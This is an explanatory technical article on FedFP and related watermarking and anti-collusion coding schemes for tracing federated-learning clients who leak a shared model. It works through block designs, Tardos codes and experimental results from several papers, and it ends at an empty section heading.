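# FedFP: tracing colluding clients who leak a federated model

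## Why a leaked federated model is hard to trace

FedFP is a watermarking scheme for neural networks trained by federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together but keep their data to themselves and send only model updates to a central server. It is meant to identify participants who leak the shared model, even if they first blend their copies to hide where the leaked version came from. Luo, Li and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Copyright protection framework for federated learning models against collusion attacks* in *Information Sciences* (volume 680, article 121161).

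Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe FedFP in a survey, *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*. They write that earlier federated schemes could handle a malicious participant who acted alone but failed when several worked together. FedFP gives each participant a different mark from an anti-collusion code, a set of marks that still identify their holders after several have been combined. An extra term in the training loss writes the mark into the model, and skip connections help place it in every batch-normalization layer. The survey reports that FedFP detects colluders effectively but gives no detection rates.

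### How every client comes to hold the model

The participants in federated learning are called clients. They are often institutions such as hospitals or banks, a few hundred at most in the setting that Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) consider in *Who Leaked the Model?*. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, set out the usual procedure. The server starts all N clients with identical parameters. In each round it picks P of them at random, and those clients train their copies on their private data and return the results. The server combines what it receives and sends a new copy to all N clients, including the ones that sat the round out. In federated averaging, a standard way of combining, the new model is the plain mean of the returned ones:

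θ_new = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_P) / P

where each θ is the full list of one model's parameters.

Each client needs the whole model because it computes an update by running the network on its own examples and adjusting the weights. A client that can train the model can also use, copy or sell it. Yu and colleagues compare this to the leak of a foundation model that Meta had released to a restricted group of users. They consider federated learning more exposed, because the procedure itself gives the model to every participant.

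A client can also steal a useful model before training ends. In one of the *BlackCATT* experiments, 20 clients trained VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model reached 86.5% accuracy by round 250 and 87.6% by round 1500, so a copy stolen at round 250 would have been only about one percentage point less accurate. The server therefore has to add the marks early, and it has to maintain them because averaging produces a new model in every round. It doesn't have the clients' data, so it can't use examples of the real task to check that a mark does no harm.

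### Proving ownership and naming the leaker

A watermark is information that someone puts into a model to show its origin later. In white-box verification, the examiner looks for the watermark in the suspect model's parameters. In black-box verification, the examiner only sends the model queries and looks at its answers. These queries are usually triggers, inputs that the owner has trained the model to answer with a chosen response.

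Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues classify FedFP as a white-box scheme. White-box marks hold more information than black-box marks and can be read more reliably, but reading them requires the suspect's weights, which a thief who runs a stolen model behind a web service has good reason to withhold. Some schemes therefore add a black-box mark common to all copies, so that a positive result might persuade a court or an arbitrator to order an inspection of the weights.

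A mark shared by all clients can verify ownership, meaning it can show that a suspect model came from the federation. In the test that Yu and colleagues define for trigger-based marks, ownership is established if the suspect model gives the planted answer to more than a set share of the triggers. WAFFLE, the first trigger-based watermark for federated learning, works this way. It gives every client the same mark, so the test result is the same whichever client leaked the model. Traceability, the ability to name the client or clients behind a leak, requires the server to give clients different copies and record who received which.

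Giving each client a distinguishable copy is hard. Yu and colleagues gave each of 100 clients its own triggers for a CIFAR-10 model, using two simple kinds of trigger pattern. With one kind, at least 89% of the clients ended up in what they call a watermark collision, where a suspect model passes the test for more than one client; with the other, at least 87% did. This was partly because the model has only ten possible answers, so the hundred clients had to share ten planted responses. Most of the mistaken identifications fell on clients with the same response as the true leaker. Yu and colleagues' own scheme, DUW, gives every client a unique response and names the client whose triggers score highest. It identified the leaker every time in their tests, even after common attempts to remove the watermark. But naming only the highest scorer assumes that there is a single leaker. *ZK-Trace* (2026),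 a later paper on tracing colluders, notes that DUW and the white-box scheme FedTracker both assign individual marks without a collusion-secure code.

### The layer that carries the mark

Batch-normalization (BN) layers sit between the other layers of many image networks and keep the numbers that pass through them in a steady range. They handle each feature channel separately, a channel being the set of values that one learned detector produces across an image. For each value the layer computes

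output = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here x is the incoming value, μ is the channel's running mean and σ is its running standard deviation, so (x − μ)/σ measures how far x is from the channel's typical value. Implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. The scale parameter γ then stretches or shrinks the result and β shifts it, with both set by training. With x = 5, μ = 3, σ = 2, γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the output is 2; if γ were −1.5, it would be −1.

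A BN layer has one γ per channel, and the sign of each γ can encode one bit, so a layer with 512 channels can hold 512 bits. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2026) report in *On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers* that γ has become the usual place for white-box marks in federated learning, because embedding them there is simple and reduces accuracy only slightly. Jiang and colleagues say that FedFP's mark is in the BN layers, but not which parameters hold it. The example below assumes the usual choice, the sign of γ.

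### Two colluders and four bits

Collusion means that several clients combine their copies of the model to hide where the result came from. The simplest method is to average the weights, as the server does in every round, which takes no training data and almost no computing time. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues gave 20 clients separate trigger-based marks and then averaged the models of two, the merged model kept a high accuracy on its task, but its response to the triggers fell sharply. Averaging damaged the marks more than any other modification in that comparison. It is hard to predict how a merged network will respond to triggers, whereas the effect of averaging on marks in the weights can be worked out by hand.

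Suppose the server gives each client a four-bit codeword, with each bit written as a sign, and all the marked γ values have the same size. Clients A and B average their copies of the model.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | + | + | − | − |
| Client B | + | − | + | − |
| Average of A and B | + | 0 | 0 | − |
| Client C (innocent) | + | + | + | − |

Where A and B have opposite signs, the average is zero and the bit can't be read. Only the first and last bits can be read. They match A and B, but they match C equally well, so an examiner with no other evidence can't choose among the three suspects.

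The result can be worse with other γ values. Let A's four values be 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.9, and B's be 0.7, −0.6, 0.8 and −0.8, which leaves their codewords unchanged. The averages are now 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.85. An examiner who looks only at signs reads these as (+,+,+,−), which is C's codeword. Bit accuracy, the share of watermark bits that the examiner reads correctly for a given client, is 100% for C and 75% for each of the two guilty clients. Accusing the client with the highest bit accuracy would therefore pick C, who is innocent.

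Such an accident is easy with four-bit codewords and rarer with longer ones. If the server sets each of 128 bits by coin toss, two colluders will agree on about 64 of them, and an innocent client has almost no chance of matching all 64. The number of agreed bits falls quickly as colluders are added, because c random codewords are expected to agree on only 1/2^(c−1) of their bits. Five colluders would agree on about 8 of the 128 bits, and an innocent client matches 8 given bits with probability 1/256. In a federation of 200, an examiner relying on those bits alone should expect nearly one innocent match per leak. The bits on which colluders differ also carry some evidence, since three colluders out of five can shift an average toward their value, but using that evidence safely requires a rule for weighing it.

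Distinct marks are therefore not enough. The server has to choose them together, taking into account how they could be combined, and has to know how many colluders the set can withstand. Few designers of federated schemes had attempted this by 2024. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) found no analysis of collusion in the earlier federated tracing work it reviewed. Two years later, *BlackCATT* still described the threat as largely overlooked and cited three exceptions: FedFP and two earlier papers by two of *BlackCATT*'s authors.

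### Who is trusted, and what colluders can do

A claim to resist collusion means little unless it specifies who might cheat and with what resources. *BlackCATT* states a common set of assumptions. The server is honest. It sees every copy of the model and writes the marks, and either the server or an independent examiner reads them after a leak. The clients want a good model, so they train properly and do not sabotage their updates. But some of them will privately alter the model before they use or sell it.

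It is less clear whether FedFP guards against a dishonest server. Jiang and colleagues classify it as a "collaborative" scheme, in which the server and clients watermark the model together, and they consider such schemes suited to settings where neither side may be trustworthy. But none of the elements of FedFP that they describe would restrain a dishonest server. A server that holds every client's marked copy can leak one and blame the client whose codeword it contains.

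Colluding clients have their own training data and their copies of the model from every round. They probably also know how the scheme works. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González point out that a federation's members are likely to have agreed on the defence themselves, and argue that a scheme should stay secure even when everything about it except a secret key is public. Colluders can also compare their copies. If the server starts each round from one averaged model and then marks each copy separately, any difference between two copies comes from the marks. A and B would find bits 2 and 3 this way, but not bits 1 and 4, on which they agree.

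With that knowledge they can try to erase the mark by altering the model until the reading points to nobody. Bit accuracy would then be near 50% for every client, the same as guessing. They can instead try to forge a mark that points to somebody else. In the example, A and B need only make bits 2 and 3 positive for the examiner to read C's codeword, and they can do this on purpose if they know that codeword. Keeping codewords secret from other clients stops A and B from deliberately targeting C, but they could still produce C's codeword by accident.

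The two failures are not equally serious, because an erased mark lets a leaker escape, whereas a forged one leads to the accusation of an innocent client. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues observe that researchers on tracing often accept a miss rate of about one half because they consider an even chance of exposure enough to deter leaks. For false accusations, they set their own limit at one in a million.

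Collusion does not require a partner. FedFP notes that one malicious participant could join the federation as two clients and receive two differently marked copies. Coalitions might otherwise stay small, because finding a willing accomplice takes effort and the accomplice might talk. A party with several false identities avoids both problems, so the number of colluders a code can withstand has to be compared with the number of memberships one party could obtain.

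## Codes that still identify clients after their marks are combined

Trappe, Wu and colleagues developed the best-known kind of anti-collusion code in *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* (2003) to trace leaked images and other media. Whether FedFP uses this kind is unconfirmed, but these codes show what an anti-collusion code can guarantee and the limits of that guarantee.

The exact definition depends on how codewords combine. In *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, an earlier conference paper, Trappe, Wu and Liu assume that when several people average their copies, the examiner recovers the logical AND of their codewords. A bit is 1 only if every colluder has a 1 in that position, so 1110 and 1101 combine to 1100. They call a code K-resilient if the AND of any K or fewer codewords contains at least one 1 and differs from the AND of every other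 group of K or fewer. The examiner can then identify the only group of K or fewer people whose codewords could have produced the recovered AND.

### Seven clients and seven bits

Trappe and colleagues construct their codewords from a balanced incomplete block design. This is an arrangement of v numbered points into blocks of k points each, in which every pair of points appears together in exactly λ blocks. The simplest case is λ = 1, where each pair appears in one block only. The v points form v(v − 1)/2 pairs and each block uses up k(k − 1)/2 of them, so the number of blocks is

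n = v(v − 1) / (k(k − 1))

Each client receives one block, and its v-bit codeword has a 0 at every position in that block and a 1 everywhere else. With v = 7 and k = 3, there are seven blocks, enough for seven clients. In the table, a client fits a reading if its codeword has a 1 wherever the reading does.

| Client's block | Codeword | Fits 0000011 (123 and 145 collude) | Fits 0000001 (246 joins them) |
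|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 0001111 | yes | yes |
| 145 | 0110011 | yes | yes |
| 167 | 0111100 | no | no |
| 246 | 1010101 | no | yes |
| 257 | 1011010 | no | no |
| 347 | 1100110 | no | no |
| 356 | 1101001 | no | yes, but innocent |

When clients 123 and 145 average their copies, the AND of their codewords is 0000011, which has zeros at positions 1 to 5. The only blocks that lie entirely within those positions are 123 and 145, so the examiner can name both colluders and clear everyone else.

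This works for any two colluders because two blocks never share more than one point. Each colluder's zeros can therefore cover at most one point of an innocent client's block. The innocent block has k points, so k − 1 colluders leave at least one point uncovered. At that position the reading has a 1 and the innocent client has a 0, which clears the client. A design with blocks of k points thus withstands up to k − 1 colluders.

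The guarantee fails with a third colluder. If 246 joins 123 and 145, the AND is 0000001, with zeros at positions 1 to 6. Block 356 now fits as well, because 123 covers its point 3, 145 covers its point 5 and 246 covers its point 6. The examiner can tell that at least three clients took part, since any two would have left two 1s in the reading. But any three of the four suspects would have produced this reading, so the examiner cannot tell which one is innocent. Clients 123, 145 and 167 all share point 1, and their AND is 0000000, which fits all seven clients. Of the 35 possible groups of three, 28 make one innocent client a suspect, and the other seven make every client a suspect.

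A larger block size k lets the code withstand more colluders but provides codewords for fewer clients. With 31 bits, blocks of three points provide codewords for 155 clients and withstand two colluders, while blocks of six provide codewords for only 31 clients and withstand five. *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* reports that, for a fixed number of colluders, the code length grows only with the square root of the number of clients.

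### What one misread bit can do

The guarantee also assumes that the examiner reads every bit correctly. Suppose 123 and 145 collude, so the correct reading is 0000011. If the examiner misreads the sixth bit as 0, the result is 0000001, and the innocent clients 246 and 356 also become suspects. Three real colluders would leave the same reading, so the examiner could wrongly conclude that at least three of the four are guilty. If the examiner instead misreads the fifth bit as 1, the result is 0000111, which fits only 123, so 145 goes undetected.

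Trappe and colleagues point out that false 1s become harder to avoid as coalitions grow. If the marks are +1 and −1, a single colluder with a −1 among three lowers the average from 1 to 1/3, but one among ten lowers it only to 0.8, which is easy to mistake for agreement. They simulated a 20-client design (v = 16, k = 4), averaging the copies of three random colluders 2,000 times at each mark strength. A higher threshold for reading a 1 caught more of the colluders but also put more innocent clients under suspicion. Stronger marks generally caught more colluders and put fewer innocent clients under suspicion, but they changed the marked content more.

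Colluders can also cause misreadings on purpose by combining their copies in some way other than a plain average. *Statistically secure anti-collusion code design for median attack robustness for practical fingerprinting* criticises anti-collusion codes for supporting too few users and for being weak against linear combinations other than the average. In the seven-client example, clients 123, 145 and 246 could add the first two copies and subtract the third. If the copies differ only in their marks, this leaves the shared part of the model intact, but the examiner would read 0101011, which fits no client. This code cannot withstand three colluders in any case, but the same method can defeat larger codes that should.

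### The first use in neural networks

In *DeepMarks* (2019), Chen, Rouhani and colleagues brought these codes to neural networks. They considered an owner who trains one model and distributes it to many users, rather than federated learning. The owner retrains each user's copy for five passes over the training data, with an extra loss term that writes that user's codeword into the weights of one layer. A federated learning server couldn't do this in the same way because it doesn't have the training data.

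Most of FedFP's tests used the 31-bit design with blocks of six, which supports 31 users and should withstand five colluders. FedFP marked a small network that recognises handwritten digits and a larger one trained on CIFAR-10. For each coalition size, it drew 1,000 random groups and averaged each group's weights in the marked layer. With up to five colluders, it identified every member of every group and accused nobody else. With more than five, several groups could match the same extracted code, and the guarantee no longer applied.

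Chen and colleagues also tried an earlier watermarking method on the CIFAR-10 network, giving each of the 31 users a distinct mark but no anti-collusion code. When three users averaged their marked layers, DeepMarks identified the colluders in 100% of cases, against 3.84% for the earlier method. The comparison overstates DeepMarks' advantage, because the earlier method had no procedure for finding colluders, so Chen and colleagues gave it one that chose at random among all the groups that fit.

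DeepMarks still identified colluders who zeroed up to 99% of the marked layer's weights and then did some retraining. Detection fell substantially, however, for small coalitions whose members first wrote their own new marks into the same layer. Colluders would have to know or guess which layer was marked, because the owner keeps this secret.

Chen and colleagues reported better detection with a larger design, which they list as v = 133 and k = 11. No such design can exist, because it would need 159.6 blocks. They probably meant k = 12, which gives 133 blocks and withstands 11 colluders.

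### Random codewords and an accusation score

Tardos codes make a weaker assumption about colluders than AND codes do. This marking assumption requires only that, at each position, the combined copy has a bit that at least one colluder had. Clients 123 and 145 in the earlier example have the same bit at positions 1, 6 and 7, so the combined copy must keep those three bits. The other four bits can form any of 16 patterns. A Tardos code allows for all of them, while an AND code identifies both colluders only if all four bits are 0.

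Marks in the weights satisfy the marking assumption under plain averaging, because the average of two positive numbers can't be negative. Further changes to the model can break this assumption. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that marks in a model's answers can violate it under averaging alone.

The server generates Tardos codewords at random. For each position it picks a secret probability, then gives each client a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. After a leak, the examiner compares the recovered bits with every client's codeword and adds up a score for each client. At each position the client's score changes by

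+√((1 − p)/p) if the client has the recovered bit

−√(p/(1 − p)) if it does not

where p is the probability that the server would give a client that bit. If p is 0.1, a match adds 3 and a mismatch subtracts 1/3. If p is 0.9, a match adds only 1/3 and a mismatch subtracts 3. Having a rare bit in common with the leaked model is therefore much stronger evidence than having a common one.

An innocent client's gains and losses cancel out on average, so its expected score is zero, but chance typically moves the score up or down by about √m after m bits. The examiner accuses only clients whose scores exceed a threshold, set high enough that the chance of accusing any innocent client is at most ε.

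The length of the code follows from the need to get guilty clients over that threshold. Whatever colluders do at the positions where their bits differ, their combined score rises by a roughly constant amount per bit. With c colluders, the average score of each is therefore proportional to m/c. For N clients the threshold is roughly proportional to √(m log(N/ε)), so m has to grow as

c² log(N/ε)

Doubling the number of colluders makes the code four times as long. Adding clients lengthens it much less. With ε at 0.001, going from 10 clients to 1,000 makes it only 1.5 times as long.

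### A bound on false accusations in federated learning

*ZK-Trace*, from September 2026, applies Tardos codes to a federated model that recognises interference with satellite navigation. The experiments used ten simulated stations as clients. One version stores 512 bits in the scale parameters of the BN layers and is designed to withstand two colluders. Another stores 2,048 bits in the model's internal features and is designed to withstand three. These codes are long compared with block designs, which can serve 12 clients and withstand two colluders with nine bits.

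The longer code keeps an innocent client's risk of being accused within a limit that holds for any pattern of recovered bits, even if the examiner misreads some of them or the coalition is larger than the designers planned for. Too many colluders or errors can still lower the guilty clients' scores and let them escape. The proof requires innocent clients' codewords to be independent of the recovered bits, so the server must keep the codewords secret.

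The researchers set the limit at one false accusation per thousand investigations. They traced all 160 leaks from a single client and 712 of 720 mixtures of two clients' copies, without naming an innocent client. These 880 trials are too few to establish a rate of one in a thousand, so confidence in the limit rests on the proof and its assumptions. The code also can't identify leakers if the mark is gone. Distillation, in which a leaker trains a new model to imitate the marked one, erased the bits in the BN layers.

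*ZK-Trace* criticises DeepMarks for assuming that the examiner extracts the codeword without error, and for not bounding false accusations for coalitions of every size. Both criticisms are fair. In the DeepMarks experiments, Chen and colleagues read the codewords well enough to identify every coalition of up to five, but they marked finished models. Averaging during federated training can introduce errors. In the coalition tests for *ZK-Trace*, a DeepMarks-type scheme accused innocent clients.

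### Whether the criticism reaches FedFP

Whether FedFP can still identify clients after their marks are combined depends on its code, and other researchers' descriptions do not establish which code it uses. Jiang and colleagues call it an anti-collusion code. Trappe and colleagues use that term for their AND codes, and Chen and colleagues adopted it from them, so a block design is plausible but unconfirmed. The length of the codewords and the number of colluders FedFP can withstand are also unconfirmed.

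If Luo and colleagues chose a block design and look for the group that exactly matches the reading, both criticisms apply to FedFP. Misread bits would also be a bigger problem than in DeepMarks, because clients keep retraining their copies and the server keeps averaging them. Accepting the closest match would help with occasional misread bits but would not by itself limit false accusations.

A Tardos code with a properly set threshold would put a known limit on the probability of accusing an innocent client. FedFP could still miss colluders if too many bits were wrong, but that limit would hold.

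## How the codeword enters the batch-normalization layers and is read back

The FedFP server first assigns each client a codeword and records the assignment. Jiang and colleagues say that a regularization loss and skip connections then place the codeword in the batch-normalization layers, but they give no formula for the loss and do not say who computes it or in which rounds. Two earlier schemes mark the same layers but divide the work in opposite ways, and comparing them narrows down how FedFP could work.

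### Who writes the mark, and when

In *FedIPR* (2021), each client embeds its own watermark by adding a penalty to its loss while training on its private data. The server then averages all the watermarks into one global model. This lets clients claim their contributions, but they all receive the same copy, so nobody can trace a leak.

In *FedTracker* (2022), the server makes a copy of the averaged model for each client and embeds that client's mark in it before sending it out. It embeds the mark by gradient descent with a small learning rate, to disturb the rest of the model as little as possible.

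Jiang and colleagues classify FedFP as a collaborative scheme, but the clients can't embed the codewords on their own. Averaging blends their marks, and if the server sent everyone the same averaged model, a client could leak it before adding its own codeword. The server therefore has to write the codewords, or at least restore them, after each averaging step. Clients could help by keeping the penalty in their local loss, so that training doesn't erase the mark. But they would then need the secret that the examiner uses to read the bits, and colluders who had it could rewrite the bits. Whether FedFP divides the work this way is unconfirmed.

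The choice of rounds for embedding matters because clients train on marked copies, and their updates can carry traces of their marks into other clients' models. According to Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, white-box schemes can typically start from the averaged model in each round and embed every mark again. FedTracker stops embedding once the marks are readable, to limit the marks' effect on the updates.

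The role of the skip connections is also unclear. A skip connection normally adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer, so data and training signals can bypass the layers in between. But a penalty computed directly from the scale parameters already reaches every BN layer without one. FedTracker joins the γ values of its BN layers into one long list and marks that list. Jiang and colleagues also don't say whether each of FedFP's layers holds the whole codeword or only part of it. Repeating the whole codeword would let an examiner correct misread bits by comparing layers, while splitting it would leave room for a longer code.

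### Reading bits through a secret matrix

The mathematics below is the general form that FedIPR and FedTracker use; FedFP's own formulas may differ. Let γ be the list of scale parameters from all the marked BN layers, and let E be a secret matrix with one row of random numbers for each bit. The examiner computes

t = Eγ

and reads bit i as 1 if tᵢ is positive and as 0 if it is negative. Each tᵢ is a weighted sum of the scale parameters. If there are three parameters, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2, and one row of E is (1, −2, 1), then t is 1.0 − 1.6 + 1.2 = 0.6 and the bit is 1.

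The earlier examples, which read each bit from the sign of a single γ, are the special case where every row of E selects one parameter. *FedMLC* (2025), a later federated scheme, uses the signs of the normalization parameters in this way. With a general matrix, the parameters can all stay positive whatever the codeword, and someone without E doesn't know which combinations of them hold the bits.

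To write a codeword, the scheme needs a loss that penalizes a bit if its tᵢ has the wrong sign or is too close to zero. A hinge loss does this. With each codeword bit bᵢ written as +1 or −1, the total loss is

L = L_task + λ Σ max(0, μ − bᵢtᵢ)

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, μ is the required margin and λ sets the strength of the mark. In the example, with μ = 1, the penalty is 0.4 if the bit should be 1 and 1.6 if it should be 0. Changing the three parameters to about 1.07, 0.67 and 1.27 raises t to 1 and removes the first penalty entirely. A client can minimize both parts of L together. A server without training data has to minimize the penalty alone, which is why it should take small steps.

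After a leak, the examiner needs the suspect model's scale parameters, the matrix and the list of codewords. FedTracker compares the extracted values with each client's mark and computes a continuous similarity score, which is more robust than a count of matching bits. That approach suits a single leaker, but FedFP has to handle extracted values that several clients may have produced together.

### What averaging does to the reading

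Suppose clients A and B average their models. Because multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, the examiner obtains

E(γ_A + γ_B)/2 = (Eγ_A + Eγ_B)/2 = (t_A + t_B)/2

With any number of colluders, the values extracted from the merged model are the averages of the values the examiner would have extracted from each copy.

The derivation requires all clients to share the same E. FedTracker gave each client its own matrix, according to *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*. With separate matrices, applying A's matrix to the merged model yields half of A's values plus half of what A's matrix extracts from B's copy, which is unrelated to B's codeword. The examiner can still look for each client's mark at reduced strength, but an anti-collusion code has no combined codeword to decode. FedFP therefore needs a shared matrix, or some other extraction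 common to all clients, for its code to work as designed.

Even with a shared matrix, the examiner has to choose a threshold. The table uses the seven-client block design again and assumes that every extracted value is exactly +1 or −1.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 123 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Client 145 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
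| Client 246 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average of 123 and 145 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Average of all three | −1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1 |

With two colluders and a threshold at zero, bits 2 to 5 are ties. In a real model the two values would differ slightly in size, so each tie would resolve to 0 or 1 more or less by chance. The block code needs all four bits to be 0, which would happen once in 16 leaks if each were a coin toss.

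With three colluders there are no ties, and a threshold at zero gives the majority vote, 0010111. No client in the design has a 1 in all four positions where the majority vote does, so the examiner would find no match. A threshold above 1/3 recovers the AND of the three codewords, 0000001, which four suspects fit.

If one of c colluders has a −1 where the others have +1, the average is 1 − 2/c. To recover the AND for coalitions of up to K, the examiner has to set the threshold between 1 − 2/K and 1. For two colluders, 0.5 is a natural choice and tolerates errors of almost 0.5 in either direction. For five, the threshold has to be between 0.6 and 1, and the best choice, 0.8, tolerates errors of less than 0.2. To withstand larger coalitions, the mark therefore needs a longer code and must be preserved more accurately through training.

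The hinge loss makes this harder because it sets a minimum magnitude for each value but no maximum. If A's value is +3 and B's is −1, both satisfy a margin of 1, but their average is +1, so the examiner would read a disagreement as agreement. A scheme that relies on the AND should penalize any distance from +1 or −1, or rescale the values before reading them. Tardos codes avoid the problem because they allow either bit wherever colluders disagree, so they can use a threshold at zero.

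Colluders don't have to contribute equally. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) treats collusion as a weighted sum with positive weights that add up to 1. If A contributes 80% and B 20%, the positions where their codewords differ come out at +0.6 or −0.6, depending on A's bit. With a threshold of 0.5, the examiner reads A's codeword and B escapes. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues likewise note that a weighted average exposes one colluder more, so A has little reason to agree to it. A person who holds both memberships also has little to gain, unless one of the identities is disposable.

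Colluding clients can also build a model by taking whole layers from different copies. A matrix that spans all the BN layers would then extract a mixture of partial sums instead of an average. If each layer held a complete codeword with its own matrix, each would identify the client it came from. That would be a good reason to mark each BN layer separately, but it is unconfirmed whether FedFP does so.

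### How white-box marks fare in federated training

The derivation shows what should happen to a cleanly embedded mark, but repeated training and averaging could still damage it. Jiang and colleagues report neither FedFP's task accuracy nor its tracing rate. The datasets, networks, and numbers of clients and colluders that Luo and colleagues used are also unconfirmed.

*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics*, which appeared in the same year as FedFP, reports an independent test of a related white-box scheme. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 52,500 images divided equally among 100 clients. Ten clients took part in each round. After each round, the server wrote a white-box mark into the weights of one convolutional layer of every copy and a black-box mark into the copy's answers to a set of triggers.

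For the white-box mark, each client received a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, at right angles to all the others, rather than a codeword from an anti-collusion code. A secret matrix shared by all clients projected the layer's 73,728 weights into that space, and the training penalty pulled the projected weights toward the client's direction. The examiner measured how well the projected weights lined up with that direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

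If c colluders average their copies, the result has a component of 1/c along each of their directions and a total length of 1/√c. Dividing the component by the length gives an expected alignment of 1/√c for each colluder, or about 0.41 for six, while an innocent client's expected alignment is 0. Because the matrix is shared, pulling a copy toward one client's direction during training also cancels traces of other clients' marks that arrive through the updates.

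Federated training had no visible effect on the white-box marks. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tested 500 random coalitions, and a threshold of 0.11 identified every member of every coalition without accusing anyone else, even when six colluders had pruned the merged model. They seem to have chosen the threshold after seeing the results, so the absence of false accusations is weaker evidence than if they had fixed it in advance. The marks were also in place by the time the shared model's accuracy passed 85.9%, the average clients reached by training alone. A client who stole the shared model as soon as it passed that average would therefore have taken a copy with a readable mark.

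These results make FedFP's approach more plausible, since it also stores marks in the parameters, but they don't show whether the BN layers can hold those marks as well. A scheme limited to scale parameters has far less space than one that can use 73,728 weights, so it may not have room for a separate direction for each client. An anti-collusion code saves space by letting clients share bits, but it depends on reading those bits correctly.

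The black-box marks did much worse. Every client's copy used the same 1,000 triggers but had its own list of planted answers, based on a Tardos code. The models learned the answers almost perfectly, and the examiner caught every client who leaked an unmodified copy alone. But when two clients averaged their models, the examiner failed to identify either in 497 of 500 cases, and with six colluders it failed every time.

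The models had apparently memorized the triggers with very few neurons, and averaging the models disrupted those neurons. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González then added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so forces the network to spread what it learns across more of them. With dropout, the examiner caught at least one colluder in every coalition while using fewer than half of the triggers. Embedding the marks less often in the later rounds saved computation but made them easier to damage.

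Digit recognition is an easy task and the network was small. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues later tried dropout on larger networks, where it didn't make the black-box marks resistant to collusion.

### Tracing without the weights

FedFP needs the suspect model's parameters to identify who leaked it. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues argue that federations can't rely on a shared black-box mark to get access to those parameters. While a leak remains unexplained, clients may stop trusting one another and end the collaboration. *BlackCATT*, which the researchers published in February 2026, tries to identify colluders from the suspect model's outputs alone.

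BlackCATT gives all clients the same 250 triggers, which start as random noise, and uses a Tardos code to assign each client its own list of answers. A black-box mark changes the model's behaviour, so the server can't easily rewrite it from scratch every round. The server averages the clients' training changes and adds the result to each marked copy, which keeps the earlier marks in place, rather than replacing every copy with one averaged model.

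The server then trains the copies to remain traceable after collusion. For each client, it picks five others at random, averages the client's model with each of theirs separately, and checks the merged models' outputs on the trigger images. An extra loss term trains the client's copy so that each merged model gives outputs belonging to one of the two clients. The server also adjusts the trigger images so that smaller differences between copies are enough to produce the right outputs.

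One problem relevant to FedFP is that separate copies gradually drift apart, and an update that improves one can harm another. The effect was much more noticeable in ResNet18, an image-recognition network with BN layers, than in the version of VGG16 that Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues used, which has no BN layers. Copies with different parameters produce different feature values, so the same normalization doesn't suit them all. The BlackCATT+FR variant limits the drift by training the copies to respond alike to 500 unlabelled pictures of artworks. Differences between copies don't accumulate in a white-box scheme that starts every round from one averaged model, although clients still train slightly different copies within each round.

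Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested BlackCATT with 20 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table shows the share of 100 random coalitions in which the examiner failed to name any colluder. Because the triggers change during training, the result depends on which version the examiner uses.

| Copies leaked at | Triggers from | VGG16, two colluders | VGG16, five colluders | ResNet18, two colluders | ResNet18, five colluders |
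|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 250 | Round 250 | 63% | 100% | 8% | 82% |
| Round 250 | Round 1500 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Round 1500 | Round 1500 | 0% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

The examiner caught every pair at the end of training, but early leaks were a serious weakness because the round-250 copies were already almost as accurate as the final ones. Keeping old versions of the triggers helps but requires more queries. Adjusting the triggers five times per round instead of once reduced the misses for early ResNet18 pairs from 72% to 43%, even with the final triggers, but lowered the model's best accuracy from 70.5% to 69.5%.

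The limit on false accusations is also less secure than in a pure Tardos code. The proof assumes that triggers are independent of the clients' planted answers, and fitting the triggers to those answers can break this assumption. No false accusations occurred at the intended limit of one in a million, but the experiments were far too small to confirm that rate. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore relaxed the limit to one in ten, where errors would be frequent enough to count. The examiner then accused an innocent client in at most 4.2% of real leaks. When the examiner queried 250 independently trained models, 8.4% led to a false accusation, close to the permitted 10%.

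In the 2024 experiments, the answer probabilities were drawn so that all the answers to a trigger were almost equally likely, which helps to catch colluders. With the same setting in BlackCATT, the examiner sometimes accused particular innocent clients, mainly after colluders had pruned and retrained a VGG16 model. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore chose less even probabilities.

BlackCATT's server must also maintain and retrain a separate model for every client. All the tests used image classifiers and clients with similar data, whereas records may differ greatly from one hospital or bank to another. A suspicious operator could recognise the noise-like triggers and refuse to answer them. Triggers that look like natural images are harder to spot but trace leaks less efficiently.

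A black-box scheme of this kind aims to catch at least one colluder, while a white-box scheme can aim to catch them all. In 2024, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González planned to use the two in sequence. The suspect model's answers would first expose one client and justify demanding the weights, and the white-box mark would then identify the rest.

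## What fine-tuning, pruning and deliberate removal do to the mark

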